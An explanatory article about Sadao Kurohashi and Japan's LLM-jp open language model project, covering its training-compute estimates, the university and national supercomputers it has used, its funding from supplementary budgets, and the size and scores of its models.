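# Sadao Kurohashi and the computing power behind Japan's open language models

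## Who is Sadao Kurohashi, and why does a language model need so much computing?

Sadao Kurohashi is a Japanese computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the use of computers to analyse and produce human language. Since April 2023 Kurohashi has headed the National Institute of Informatics (NII), a research institute that also runs Japan's academic computer network. In May 2023 Kurohashi started LLM-jp, an open project that builds large language models (LLMs), the kind of software behind ChatGPT, and publishes the models with their training data and methods. These models need very large amounts of computing, and a few big organisations control most of the machines that can supply it. LLM-jp has therefore had to make do with university machines, a state-run supercomputer and rented commercial clusters.

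Most of Kurohashi's earlier career was at Kyoto University. Kurohashi's 2022 lecture slides on neural language processing and its social uses, *ニューラル自然言語処理の進展と社会課題への取り組み*, list doctoral study from 1991, junior posts from 1994, five years as an associate professor at the University of Tokyo from 2001, and a Kyoto professorship from 2006. A United Nations biography adds a 1994 doctorate in electrical engineering. Much of the work went into tools and data for other researchers. JUMAN splits Japanese text, which has no spaces, into words, and KNP works out how the words in a sentence depend on one another. Kurohashi's group also built annotated text collections and a Japanese version of BERT, an influential language model from 2018. According to the National Institute of Informatics' *Director General Sadao Kurohashi Selected as an ACL Fellow 2025* (2025), the Association for Computational Linguistics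 made Kurohashi a Fellow in December 2025 for contributions to language processing and machine translation, particularly for Japanese.

The 2022 slides also list eleven large language models released since 2019. Eight came from OpenAI, Google, Google's sister company DeepMind, Meta, and Microsoft working with Nvidia. Two came from the Japanese messaging company LINE, and one from BigScience, an international research collaboration.

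### From an emergency panel to LLM-jp

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. On 14 March 2023, the board of Japan's Association for Natural Language Processing held a 40-minute emergency panel, "Will ChatGPT be the end of natural language processing?", at the association's annual meeting. Kurohashi, one of five panellists, answered "YES" in the slides (Association for Natural Language Processing, *ChatGPTで自然言語処理は終わるのか*, 2023). Kurohashi expected ChatGPT and its successors to take over the field's traditional tasks, from splitting sentences into words to translation and summarising, within a few years and perhaps within one. Kurohashi also expected a new kind of language research to follow, closer to people and society, on subjects such as emotion, persuasion, education and the reliability of information.

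Kurohashi argued that this research needed completely open language models. ChatGPT's training text contained very little Japanese, and Kurohashi also cited Japanese culture and economic security in concluding that Japan had to have its own open model, trained on enough good Japanese text. Another slide came from a survey for the Japan Science and Technology Agency, based on interviews with several dozen AI researchers. According to the survey, such work required tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do the training arithmetic, and was too hard for universities or any single Japanese company. On the last slide, Kurohashi nevertheless urged everyone to build an open model together.

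The study group that became LLM-jp met in May 2023 with about 30 researchers. "We would get nowhere without studying LLMs first," Kurohashi recalled in *Collaboration over Competition* (2024), an interview in the institute's magazine, NII Today. Anyone who agreed with the aims could join. Membership passed 1,500 by June 2024, and by July 2026 it had reached more than 2,800 people from over 700 institutions, according to Kurohashi's progress report to the education ministry, *「生成AIモデルの透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発拠点形成事業」令和7年度実績報告* (2026). The members divided the work among groups for text collection, model building, tuning and evaluation, and later added groups for computing infrastructure and safety.

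Nobody in the model-building group had solid experience of training a model with more than 10 billion parameters on more than ten servers, according to the project's technical paper, *LLM-jp* (2024). The group first aimed to build a 13-billion-parameter model within a few months, mainly to go through the whole process once. It released that model, LLM-jp-13B, in October 2023.

In April 2024 NII opened the Research and Development Center for Large Language Models (LLMC), with Kurohashi as director, to carry out an education ministry project on the transparency and reliability of generative AI. The centre builds models, studies their transparency and reliability, and works on improving their design. By July 2026 it had 149 people, 60 of them research assistants. LLM-jp continues, and the centre hosts it. Kurohashi (2024, *LLM-jp*) explained in a lecture that LLM-jp is completely open, while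 the centre may keep some work closed, such as joint research with companies.

### What the project publishes

Many developers now release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but they may keep the training text and training details secret. A fully open model also comes with its training data and methods. LLM-jp aims to build fully open models for commercial and non-commercial use, and its members also publish their tools, technical notes, discussions and failures.

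The *LLM-jp* paper records the failures in training the project's first model and the days lost, which is useful for anyone planning a similar run. The project had prepared a cluster of 16 servers with 128 GPUs, but a fault in how the network spread its traffic caused data loss between the GPUs. The engineers could not fix it before the starting date, so they trained on 12 servers. The run then stopped several times, and somebody had to restart it by hand.

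Open training data also lets researchers trace a model's output back to the text it learned from. In one example from Kurohashi's lecture, the search tool returned a Wikipedia passage on the old belief that a giant catfish under the ground causes earthquakes, along with its web address and the exact point in training at which it was used, step 28,955 of 61,000. Snapshots from the middle of training show how a model learns. In a study that Kurohashi presented to the ministry, researchers examined five sizes of a later LLM-jp model at 16 stages of training each, and found that the models first learn Japanese and English separately and only later form links between them. Neither investigation would be possible with only a finished open-weight model.

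### Tokens, parameters and chips

A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Kurohashi (2024) explained this at a symposium with a toy example of five sentence fragments, each containing the Japanese for "I" and "apple" followed by a verb. The verb is "ate" in three of them, "bit into" in one and "punched" in one. The probability of "ate" is therefore 0.6, and the probability of "punched" is 0.2.

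Counting works for short phrases, but most long phrases never occur twice in any collection. A large language model instead calculates the probabilities, using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The "13B" in LLM-jp-13B means that it has 13 billion parameters. The model handles text in tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word. LLM-jp's first model had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, drawn from Japanese, English and program code.

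Training starts with a forward pass, in which the model processes a stretch of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next tokens and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. In the backward pass, it works back through the model to find how each parameter affected the loss. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. To train LLM-jp-13B, the program repeated these steps over nearly 300 billion tokens.

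All of this is multiplication and addition, and GPUs can do many of these operations at once. Engineers usually install eight GPUs in each server, or node, and connect the nodes with a fast network so that they can work on one model together.

### Where the factor of six comes from

The total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, its training compute, follows a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

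*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) sets out the reasoning, and Farhadi and Pratt (2026) were still teaching the rule at the University of Washington in March 2026. In the forward pass, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number from the previous layer and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter for each token.

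For each parameter, the backward pass calculates how the loss changes with the parameter, which the program uses to adjust the parameter, and how the loss changes with its input, which the program needs to continue to the previous layer. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition, so the backward pass takes four operations. With the two from the forward pass, the total is six operations per parameter.

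The same count works for whole blocks of parameters. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, passes N tokens through a layer with P × M parameters. The forward pass needs one matrix multiplication, which takes 2NPM operations. The backward pass needs two more of the same size, so the total is 6NPM, or six times the tokens times the parameters. Chip makers usually state peak speeds the same way, counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. Dividing the total number of operations by a chip's peak speed therefore gives the time the chip would need at that speed.

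The rule leaves out part of attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in the passage. The computing this part needs rises with the length of the passage. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of a model about 8,000 numbers wide, in which attention would need as much computing as everything else only at passages of some 64,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens it adds about 6%, small enough to ignore in a rough estimate.

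The models described so far are dense, meaning that they use every parameter to process every token. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model instead has many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component that sends each token to only a few of them. Only the parameters used for that token, called active parameters, count in the rule. One of LLM-jp's 2026 models has 32 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active. Training it takes about 23 billion operations per token, compared with 78 billion for the much smaller but dense LLM-jp-13B. This reduces only the arithmetic, since the GPUs must still hold all 32 billion parameters in memory, and moving tokens between experts adds network traffic.

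Developers use so much computing because larger models trained on more text perform better, though the gains come slowly. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.05 if developers choose the model size well, so ten times the computing lowers the loss by about 11%.

Developers must also choose how to divide the computing between parameters and text. For its first model, LLM-jp used roughly 20 tokens per parameter, a rule of thumb from DeepMind's Chinchilla study. At that ratio, doubling the parameters also means doubling the text, which quadruples the computing.

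### How long a 13-billion-parameter model takes

LLM-jp-13B has 13 billion parameters. It was trained on 270 billion tokens, plus 27 billion higher-quality tokens in the final stage, for a total of about 300 billion. The rule gives 6 × 13 billion × 300 billion, or about 2.3 × 10²² operations.

The training time is that number of operations divided by the number of GPUs and by the speed each one actually reaches, a formula that the research group EleutherAI gives alongside the rule. The project used Nvidia A100 chips, which peak at roughly 300 trillion operations a second, according to the technical notes *VRAM Estimation*. No training run reaches the peak, because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. At 40% of peak, 96 A100s perform about 1.15 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, and the training takes a little over 23 days, compared with more than six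 years on a single A100.

The table gives the same calculation for larger models, again at 40% of peak.

| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | On 96 A100s | On 960 A100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | 300 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 23.5 days | 2.4 days |
| 26 billion | 300 billion | 4.7 × 10²² | 47 days | 4.7 days |
| 26 billion | 600 billion | 9.4 × 10²² | 94 days | 9.4 days |
| 130 billion | 3 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.4 years | 235 days |

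A model ten times the size, trained on ten times the text, needs a hundred times the computing. The last column is optimistic because it's based on ten times as many GPUs working ten times as fast. Whether they do depends on the network, and LLM-jp's trouble in going from 96 GPUs to 128 shows how easily this scaling can fail.

On 96 GPUs, arranged as 12 nodes of eight A100s, the project measured an average of 170,000 tokens a second. That is about 46% of peak, somewhat better than the 40% assumed in the estimate above. The *LLM-jp* paper gives about 21 days as the shortest possible time for the run. With the stoppages it took 26 days, which lowered the average to around 36% of peak.

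A single training run is also only part of the computing needed to develop a model. To choose the second version of its 13-billion-parameter model, LLM-jp trained seven candidates, five with 7 billion parameters and two with 13 billion, and compared text collections, vocabulary sizes, model sizes and amounts of text. The group's own new collection of Japanese web text gave better results than two alternatives, and both a larger model and more text helped, but the comparison of vocabularies was inconclusive. LLM-jp released the best of the seven. By the six-operations rule, the other six together used about four times as much computing as the released model.

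## Which machines has LLM-jp used, and who pays for them?

LLM-jp trains its models on machines that it shares with other users or rents for a fixed period. It started in 2023 with 96 GPUs on a university platform, and two years later it had 1,528 newer ones on a national supercomputer. The education ministry now pays for most of this computing, largely from supplementary budgets that the government must draw up again each year.

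### mdx, the universities' platform

Nine national universities and two research institutes run mdx, a cloud platform for research that opened in 2021. The institutes are NII and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), which also runs the ABCI supercomputer. Suzumura, Sugiki and colleagues (2022) report in *mdx* that the platform has 368 nodes with ordinary processors and 40 GPU nodes. Each GPU node has eight Nvidia A100 chips, for a total of 320.

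On mdx, a program called a hypervisor divides the physical servers into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. A research group can install whatever it likes on its virtual machines, ask for more GPUs when it needs them, and open a machine to the outside world, for example to run a public website. Users of a conventional supercomputer have to work with the operating system and software its administrators installed, and their jobs wait in a queue. A fast internal network connects mdx's virtual machines, so a group can also join many of them to train one model, as LLM-jp did. More than 50 projects were using mdx within months of its launch, in fields such as materials science and medical data analysis.

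The partners run mdx without profit but charge users for maintenance. Suzumura and colleagues wanted a fairer system than first come, first served, which had let the best-funded groups occupy supercomputers. Researchers can get time through JHPCN, a network of university computing centres that invites applications once a year. Yamakata (2025), in *【JHPCN】2026年度共同研究課題募集のご案内*, invited any group of two or more researchers to apply for FY2026. A successful group gets about ¥1 million worth of mdx time and must present its work at a symposium in July. JHPCN also added a second system, mdx II, in its *Call for Proposal of Joint Research Projects in Fiscal Year 2026* (2025).

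LLM-jp needed far more than an ordinary grant. In *LLMをめぐる諸課題*, Kurohashi (2023) names three funders for its first 12 nodes: NII, JHPCN and the AI research centre of RIKEN, a national research institute. Those nodes held 96 of the platform's 320 GPUs. LLM-jp later used 16 nodes with 128 GPUs, or 40% of the 2022 total. This is close to the crowding Suzumura and colleagues wanted to prevent, although LLM-jp publishes what it makes with its share.

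Even all of mdx would have been small for the models LLM-jp wanted to build next. Oda (2025) estimates in a talk on LLM-jp's work, *Collaborative Development of Foundation Models at Japanese Academia*, that a 175-billion-parameter model, the size of GPT-3, needs hundreds to thousands of H100s, a later and faster Nvidia chip.

### ABCI, the national AI supercomputer

AIST has run ABCI, short for AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure, since August 2018. According to AIST's *ABCI 3.0* (2025), the current version opened in January 2025 with 766 nodes and 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips, in a server room about as large as a basketball court. *ABCI 3.0* (Takano, Takizawa and colleagues, 2024) gives its peak speed as 6.22 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Its peak speed is 7 to 13 times that of the previous version, depending on the type of calculation.

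LLM-jp had about a quarter of this machine in FY2025. At 40% of its peak speed, that quarter could do the computation for training LLM-jp-13B in about ten and a half hours, compared with more than 23 days on the 96 A100s. In practice it would take longer, because a model that small does not split efficiently across 1,500 chips.

ABCI's users pay in points, based on how many nodes they use and for how long. Universities, public institutes and non-profit organisations in Japan can apply for a discount called "development acceleration use". Under the conditions in ABCI's *Development Acceleration Use*, the work must involve advanced AI, such as building or tuning models, preparing training data or training specialists. Applicants must let AIST publish the names of the project, the organisation and the person in charge, and submit a public report every year. AIST reviews each application before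 granting the discount.

The publicity rules are little burden to LLM-jp, since it publishes its work anyway, but they would be harder for a company with trade secrets to follow. In FY2024 small and medium-sized companies could get the discount in their own right, but from FY2025 a company qualifies only if public research money pays for the project.

### How this differs from owning a cluster

LLM-jp has to apply for its share of ABCI, and the allocation ends with the fiscal year in March. A company that owns a cluster can use all of it for one model for as long as it likes.

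The change of fiscal year left LLM-jp short of computing power in April 2026. ABCI (2026) announced that the new year's service would start on 30 April, at first only for existing users. In the list of machines that Kurohashi gave the education ministry in July 2026, LLM-jp's time on ABCI starts in May and its time on a rented cluster in mid-June, which leaves only mdx, with at most 128 A100s, for April. LLM-jp was then in the middle of a training run that had begun the previous September. In April 2025, by contrast, it still had 424 H100s on a commercial cluster while it waited for ABCI to become available in the middle of the month.

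Users of a shared machine also have to accept the operator's decisions about maintenance and electricity. For long reservations in FY2026, AIST offers no compensation if it limits power to keep the system stable. A company that owns its cluster faces the same physical limits but can choose which jobs to slow down.

Buying GPUs would have been expensive, though. In a January 2026 budget summary, the education ministry allowed up to ¥5 billion for each installation of about 500 new GPUs at an existing computing centre, or roughly ¥10 million per GPU. At that price, the ¥4.7 billion the ministry had just set aside for NII's computing would buy about 470 GPUs, about half the 944 that LLM-jp can use on ABCI and a rented cluster for most of FY2026. Purchased chips would last for several years, but they would soon be out of date, and NII would also have to pay for electricity and staff to run them.

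### From one support scheme to the next

LLM-jp outgrew mdx within months. In November 2023 it joined ABCI's second support programme for building language models and used the older version of the machine to try training a model with about 175 billion parameters. Kurohashi was then planning a research centre with about 30 researchers and engineers and roughly 500 H100s.

Training of the 172B model began in April 2024 with support from GENIAC, an economy ministry programme that helps Japanese developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt) with money and computing. The ministry runs GENIAC through NEDO, a state agency that funds industrial research. According to Oda's overview for FY2024, several ministries support this kind of work. The economy ministry is responsible for GENIAC and ABCI and helps pay for other computing centres. The education ministry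 supports NII, the communications ministry has a research institute that trains its own models, and the Cabinet Office supports medical models.

NII Today lists two more sources of computing for 2024. From May to September LLM-jp used TSUBAME4.0, a supercomputer at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, where Rio Yokota of LLM-jp's model-building group was a professor. In August it began renting GPU servers from Sakura Internet, a Japanese cloud company. Kurohashi (2025), in *LLM-jp/NII-LLMC*, puts the Sakura cluster at 100 nodes with 800 H100s, more than the 500 in the earlier plan.

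Within one year, LLM-jp had drawn on mdx, GENIAC, TSUBAME4.0 and Sakura. This gave the project enough GPUs, but every new machine means copying data, setting up the software again and looking for faults like the network fault it had met on mdx.

The move to ABCI 3.0 began with a project under Kurohashi from January to March 2025. The researchers looked for good training settings for a mixture-of-experts model. Kurohashi's main ABCI project ran throughout FY2025 and produced the first LLM-jp-4 models. NII added a second project in July 2025 for research on transparency and reliability.

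In November NII added a third, which lent ABCI time to outside teams in a competition to tune LLM-jp's models. The winner of the mathematics task got 92.3% of the answers right. The top three teams on that task had all used the ABCI time, perhaps partly because stronger teams were more likely to ask for it.

### The GPUs, year by year

The table lists LLM-jp's main machines but leaves out GENIAC and TSUBAME4.0. Kurohashi gave the figures for FY2026 (the year to March 2027) in July 2026.

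| Year | Machine | GPUs | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | mdx | 96 A100 | First model |
| 2024 | Sakura | 800 H100 | From August |
| 2024 | mdx | 128 A100 | |
| FY2025 | Sakura | 424 H100 | April |
| FY2025 | ABCI | 1,528 H200 | Mid-April to March |
| FY2025 | mdx | 128 A100 | |
| FY2026 | ABCI | 1,528 H200 | May and June |
| FY2026 | ABCI | 640 H200 | July to March |
| FY2026 | Sakura | 304 B200 | Mid-June to March |
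| FY2026 | mdx | Up to 128 A100 | |

Kurohashi's November 2025 slides list 1,536 H200 GPUs on ABCI, but they also list 191 nodes. At eight GPUs per node, that makes 1,528 GPUs, which is the number in the July 2026 report and 24.9% of the whole machine. Since July 2026, LLM-jp has had 640 GPUs, which fill 80 nodes, or 10.4% of the machine.

Multiplying the number of GPUs by the months gives a better comparison between the two years. On ABCI, LLM-jp had about 17,600 GPU-months in FY2025 and has about half that, 8,800, in FY2026. With the Sakura clusters included, the total falls by 35%, from about 18,000 to 11,700. But the B200 is newer and faster than the H200. If each B200 counts as roughly two H200s, the total falls by only about 19%.

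### Why did the share of ABCI fall?

Kurohashi's report gives no reason for the cut. The most likely one is that ABCI had too many users.

In an August 2025 notice, ABCI (2025) warned that demand was well above projections and that users might hold more points than the machine had capacity for. AIST began restricting new points on 21 August. In October it stopped issuing them for the rest of the fiscal year and turned away new groups, according to a second notice (ABCI, 2025). LLM-jp, which had a quarter of the machine, accounted for a large part of the demand.

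AIST began FY2026 with a cap on the points users could apply for. The points still did not last, and on 30 October 2026 ABCI (2026) again announced that there would be no new points for the year.

The timing of the cut also fits a new discount in ABCI's *Advance Notice* (2026). Users who reserve at least 32 nodes for 90 days or more, between 1 July 2026 and 30 March 2027, get a further 15% off, which lowers the price of a node from 270 points a day to 229.5. LLM-jp's 80 nodes from July to March would qualify, and over the full 273 days they would cost about 5.0 million points instead of 5.9 million. Kurohashi's report does not mention the discount, so the match in dates may be a coincidence.

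LLM-jp may also have chosen to move some of its work. In November 2025 Kurohashi planned to train the project's largest model for six months on 64 nodes of H200s, starting around January 2026. The April gap would have come halfway through that run. By July 2026 the plan was to train a somewhat larger model on 256 of the B200s at Sakura until the end of the fiscal year. LLM-jp may have rented the B200s because of the shortage on ABCI, or it may have wanted the newer chips and given up ABCI nodes to pay for them. A smaller budget is less likely to be the reason, because the supplementary money for NII's project had gone up.

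### Who pays, and until when?

The education ministry funds LLMC, Kurohashi's centre at NII, through a project subsidy. In the 2024 interview in NII Today, Kurohashi said the centre's annual budget was ¥700 million, excluding computing. The centre had ¥4 billion for computing from the previous year's supplementary budget, an amount he considered sufficient.

More precisely, the supplementary amount was ¥4.242 billion, according to a project sheet from the education ministry (MEXT, 2023). The ministry had also requested ¥2.987 billion in the regular budget for FY2024, about four times what the project got from that budget. The project's regular budget has hardly changed since then, and the large sums have still come from supplementary budgets, as the ministry's summaries for FY2025 and FY2026 show.

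| Regular budget | Supplementary budget of the year before |
|---|---|
| FY2024: ¥0.7 billion | FY2023: ¥4.2 billion |
| FY2025: ¥0.8 billion | FY2024: ¥4.2 billion |
| FY2026: ¥0.8 billion | FY2025: ¥4.7 billion |

The regular budget for FY2025 was ¥820 million, according to a Cabinet Office list. Over the three years, supplementary budgets supplied about 85% of the money. The ministry says the latest ¥4.7 billion is for securing large-scale computing, so that NII can keep up with research abroad.

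NII spends some of the education ministry's money on discounted time on ABCI, which the economy ministry already subsidises. That money therefore goes back to another part of the government.

This arrangement has given LLM-jp far more computing power than its regular budget could buy, but it makes planning difficult. The centre can count on roughly enough money for its staff and ordinary research, while GPU funding depends on a new decision each year. A training run can last most of a year, and the one on the B200s is due to end just as LLM-jp's current allocations run out.

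In August 2026 the education ministry requested ¥378.9 billion for AI in scientific research in FY2027, compared with ¥56.4 billion in the regular FY2026 budget. The actual increase is smaller than the difference between these figures, because the field also received tens of billions of yen from the FY2025 supplementary budget. The requested total covers much more than NII's project and does not show the project's share.

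The ministry's project ends in March 2029. In the July 2026 report, Kurohashi wrote only that NII would look into ways to secure a budget to continue the centre's work. Related projects bring in some money but cannot replace long-term funding. One on AI for education also ends in FY2028, and a study of AI for reviewing grant applications ends a year earlier.

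## How large are LLM-jp's training runs beside those of US companies?

LLM-jp's largest training runs take about 2 × 10²⁴ operations each. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, took roughly 16 times as many, and the leading US companies have probably used far more since. LLM-jp first trained at its current scale in 2024, with its 172B model, and its largest runs have hardly grown since, although it has had more and newer GPUs.

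The operation counts in the table apply the six-operations rule to active parameters only. The last row assumes that the model now in training will use as much training text as the other LLM-jp-4 models.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-13B | 13 billion | 0.3 trillion | 2.3 × 10²² | October 2023 |
| LLM-jp-3 172B | 172 billion | 2.1 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | December 2024 |
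| LLM-jp-3 8x13B | 22 billion | 2.1 trillion | 2.8 × 10²³ | March 2025 |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 8.6 billion | 11.7 trillion | 6.1 × 10²³ | April 2026 |
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | 3.8 billion | 11.7 trillion | 2.7 × 10²³ | April 2026 |
| LLM-jp-4 33B | 33 billion | 11.7 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | August 2026 |
| LLM-jp-4 305B-A29B | 29 billion | 11.7 trillion (assumed) | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | In training until March 2027 |

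### The 172B model and its false start

After its first 13B model, LLM-jp wanted to build one the size of GPT-3. It released no model from its 175B trial on ABCI. LLM-jp originally planned to use about 1.3 trillion tokens, according to slides by Jun Suzuki, one of the leaders of the model-building group. By the time training began in April 2024 on computing from GENIAC, the plan had changed to 172 billion parameters and 2.1 trillion tokens, which takes about 60% more computing than the original plan.

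The first attempt failed. In the 2024 interview in NII Today, Kurohashi mentioned only "some hiccups during training". Oda (2025), in *LLM-jp-3 and beyond*, traced the failure to one wrong number in the optimizer, the part of the training program that adjusts the parameters.

LLM-jp uses a common optimizer called AdamW. For each parameter, AdamW keeps a running average of the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with that parameter, and a second average of the gradient's square. Leaving out some details, it then changes the parameter by

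learning rate × average gradient ÷ (√average squared gradient + ε)

The division makes steps similar in size whether a parameter's gradients are large or small. The small number ε (epsilon) is there only to prevent division by zero, and developers usually set it to 10⁻⁸. LLM-jp had used 10⁻⁵, the value in Meta's technical report on Llama 2.

In a large model, many gradients are far smaller than 10⁻⁵. If a gradient is steady at 10⁻⁷, an ε of 10⁻⁸ leaves the step at about 91% of its intended size, but an ε of 10⁻⁵ cuts it to about 1%. The mistake is easy to miss because the loss still falls, but more slowly. In LLM-jp's tests, training was about three times as fast with the smaller value. The group reported the results to other Japanese developers and found that others had the same problem.

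LLM-jp had to restart training of its 172B, 13B and 1.8B models. It later published two versions of the 172B model from the failed attempt, trained on 0.7 trillion and 1.4 trillion tokens, in NII's *Release of LLM-jp-3 172B alpha1 and alpha2*. If both come from the same run, that run took at least 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, or two thirds as many as the finished model.

The second attempt ended on 13 December 2024, and NII released the model on 24 December. According to NII (2024), it scored higher than GPT-3.5 on LLM-jp's own Japanese tests and on the leaderboard that GENIAC used. GPT-3.5 was by then two years old. NII also described the model as the largest in the world with open training data. The release drew criticism because NII called the model open but gave it a restrictive licence. LLM-jp has since adopted a policy of releasing its models under the Apache License 2.0, which allows commercial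 use.

LLM-jp built the 8x13B, a mixture-of-experts model with 73 billion parameters, by starting from its finished 13B model and training it on another 2.1 trillion tokens. This took about an eighth of the computing used for the 172B, yet in October 2025 Oda called the 8x13B the project's best model so far. In the early 2025 project on ABCI, the researchers had tested learning rates and an extra penalty term that helps keep this kind of model stable.

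In May 2025 NII released an improved version with more training on following instructions, described in its *Release of LLM-jp-3.1 Series Instruct4*. Kurohashi reported that the model beat the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on a test of Japanese conversation but was still weak in English.

### Smaller models and more text

For LLM-jp-4, the project trained smaller models on much more text. It trained the dense 33B model, called "32B" in earlier plans, on about 350 tokens per parameter, compared with only about 12 for the earlier 172B model. In 2023, LLM-jp had used 20 tokens per parameter as a guide. A small model needs extra text to match the quality of a larger one, but it is cheaper to run afterwards, which matters because LLM-jp wants universities and small companies to use its models.

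The project used a lot of computing power on tests before settling on this approach. Suzuki's slides from November 2025 describe two experimental models, with 1.3 billion and 7.7 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens of English and then on 3.5 trillion tokens that include Japanese. By the six-operations rule, the larger one took 8.8 × 10²³ operations, about 40% of the 172B model's total.

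The researchers also wanted to test five possible changes to the training text, such as adding a collection of mathematical writing. Trying every combination would have meant training 32 models, at a cost of millions of yen each. Instead, they trained eight, using combinations that still let them separate the effects of the changes. Only adding the mathematical writing clearly helped.

The final collection has about 19.5 trillion tokens, of which LLM-jp used about 10.5 trillion for the main training. A later stage used about another 1.2 trillion, including text written by other language models. Only about 700 billion tokens of the collection, less than 4%, are Japanese, according to NII's *Release of New Japanese LLMs* (2026). Oda estimates that only about a trillion tokens of open Japanese text exist. LLM-jp-3 had used a balance of Japanese and English, but in tests, models trained on a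 mix with far more English did about as well on Japanese tasks. Without that result, LLM-jp would have had trouble finding enough text for runs of this length.

### How good are the LLM-jp-4 models?

NII's main comparison uses Japanese MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks with follow-up questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 graded the answers out of ten. LLM-jp-4 8B scored 7.54 and the 32B-A3B scored 7.82, compared with 7.29 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 7.14 for Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The dense 33B later scored 8.00.

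GPT-4o is a 2024 model, far behind the best models of December 2026. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scored up to 8.98 on the same test, although it graded its own answers.

Even the lead over GPT-4o depends on the test and the reasoning setting. The LLM-jp scores are for a medium reasoning setting, in which the model works through a problem at some length before answering. At the low setting, the 8B model gets 7.23, slightly less than GPT-4o. On two other Japanese tests listed in LLM-jp's model card for the 33B, one on safety and one on single questions, GPT-4o scores higher than all three LLM-jp-4 models.

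The models compare better on Japanese culture. On a multiple-choice test written by NII, with questions such as how to behave in a hot-spring bath, the 32B-A3B got 55% right and the 8B got 47%, according to Kurohashi's July 2026 report. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b got 34%, and Qwen3-8B got 21%.

The scores also help explain why LLM-jp chose a mixture-of-experts design for its largest model. The 32B-A3B used less than half as much computing as the 8B and did better on Japanese MT-Bench. The dense 33B used almost nine times as much computing as the 32B-A3B and scored only 0.18 points higher.

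Murata (2026) notes in *なぜいま30Bクラスのオープンモデルが“熱い”のか* that Meta, Nvidia and Alibaba all released open-weight models of around 30 billion parameters in the days before the 33B came out on 18 August 2026. The testing company Artificial Analysis rated Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter model above its estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, two US flagship models of earlier generations. A model of this size can therefore perform well above GPT-4o. Alibaba had trained its earlier Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, about three times as much text as LLM-jp used. Training the 33B on that much text would have taken about 7 × 10²⁴ operations.

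On 28 September NII released improved versions of all three models as LLM-jp-4.1. According to NII's *大規模言語モデル「LLM-jp-4.1」シリーズを公開* (2026), they are better at mathematics and science, give more concise answers and can call other programs. These gains came from better tuning after the main training, and tuning takes far less computing than the main training does. For the April models, LLM-jp tuned on 5.4 billion tokens of example answers, according to ABCI. One pass through that text takes less than a thousandth of the computing of the main training. The next version, LLM-jp-4.2, will add reinforcement learning, which needs more computing because the model has to write large numbers of answers during training.

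### Plans and delays

In the 2024 interview, Kurohashi said he hoped to build a model with over a trillion parameters in FY2025, if the budget was approved, to match the estimated size of GPT-4.

A dense model of that size, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, about 55 times as many as the 172B model. Even if trained on the same 2.1 trillion tokens as the 172B, it would take about six times as many. A mixture-of-experts design would have needed far less computation. But the supplementary budget for computing did not grow for FY2025, and when that year ended in March 2026, the largest dense model in training was the 33B.

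The more modest plans that Kurohashi presented in November 2025 also slipped.

| Model | Plan in November 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | Finish training around January 2026 | Released in April 2026 |
| 30B-A3B | Start in December, train for 2.5 months | Released in April 2026 as 32B-A3B |
| Dense 32B | Finish training around March 2026 | Released in August 2026 as 33B |
| 235B-A22B | Start around January 2026, train for 6 months | Started in July 2026 as 305B-A29B |

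The two smaller models were roughly on time, allowing for the tuning and testing between the end of training and release. The dense model was about five months late. The GPU shortage in April 2026 and a slower but more reliable way of dividing the work between GPUs probably explain some of the delay.

LLM-jp has changed the size of its largest model twice. In April 2026, NII put it at 332 billion parameters, 31 billion of them active, but LLM-jp later settled on 305 billion and 29 billion. Training was originally due to end around July 2026 and is now due to end in March 2027. LLM-jp's list of releases includes the 4.1 models but not yet the 305B model.

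### What does a run cost?

One of Oda's slides lists "12k GPU (H200) days" and a cost of about $10 million for training a 32B model on 10 trillion tokens. The number of GPU-days must be too low. The run takes about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, and an H200 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Even at constant peak speed, 12,000 GPU-days would cover little more than half the run.

The numbers fit if the slide's figure of 12,000 is in node-days. Each node has eight GPUs, so that would be 96,000 GPU-days, and the run would need to reach only about 23% of peak speed. The price would be about $4.30 an hour for each GPU. If the figure really is in GPU-days, the price would be about $35 an hour, and renting a GPU for three months would cost more than the roughly ¥10 million that the education ministry allows for buying one.

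At 23% of peak, the run would be half as efficient as LLM-jp's first one, which averaged about 46% while it was running. One reason, according to Oda, is that the fastest arrangement for the 32B model did well in short tests but tended to exhaust the GPUs' memory or cause hardware errors in the real run, so the engineers chose a slower one. They also kept to 16-bit arithmetic. Eight-bit is faster, but a 13B test model trained with it turned out slightly worse.

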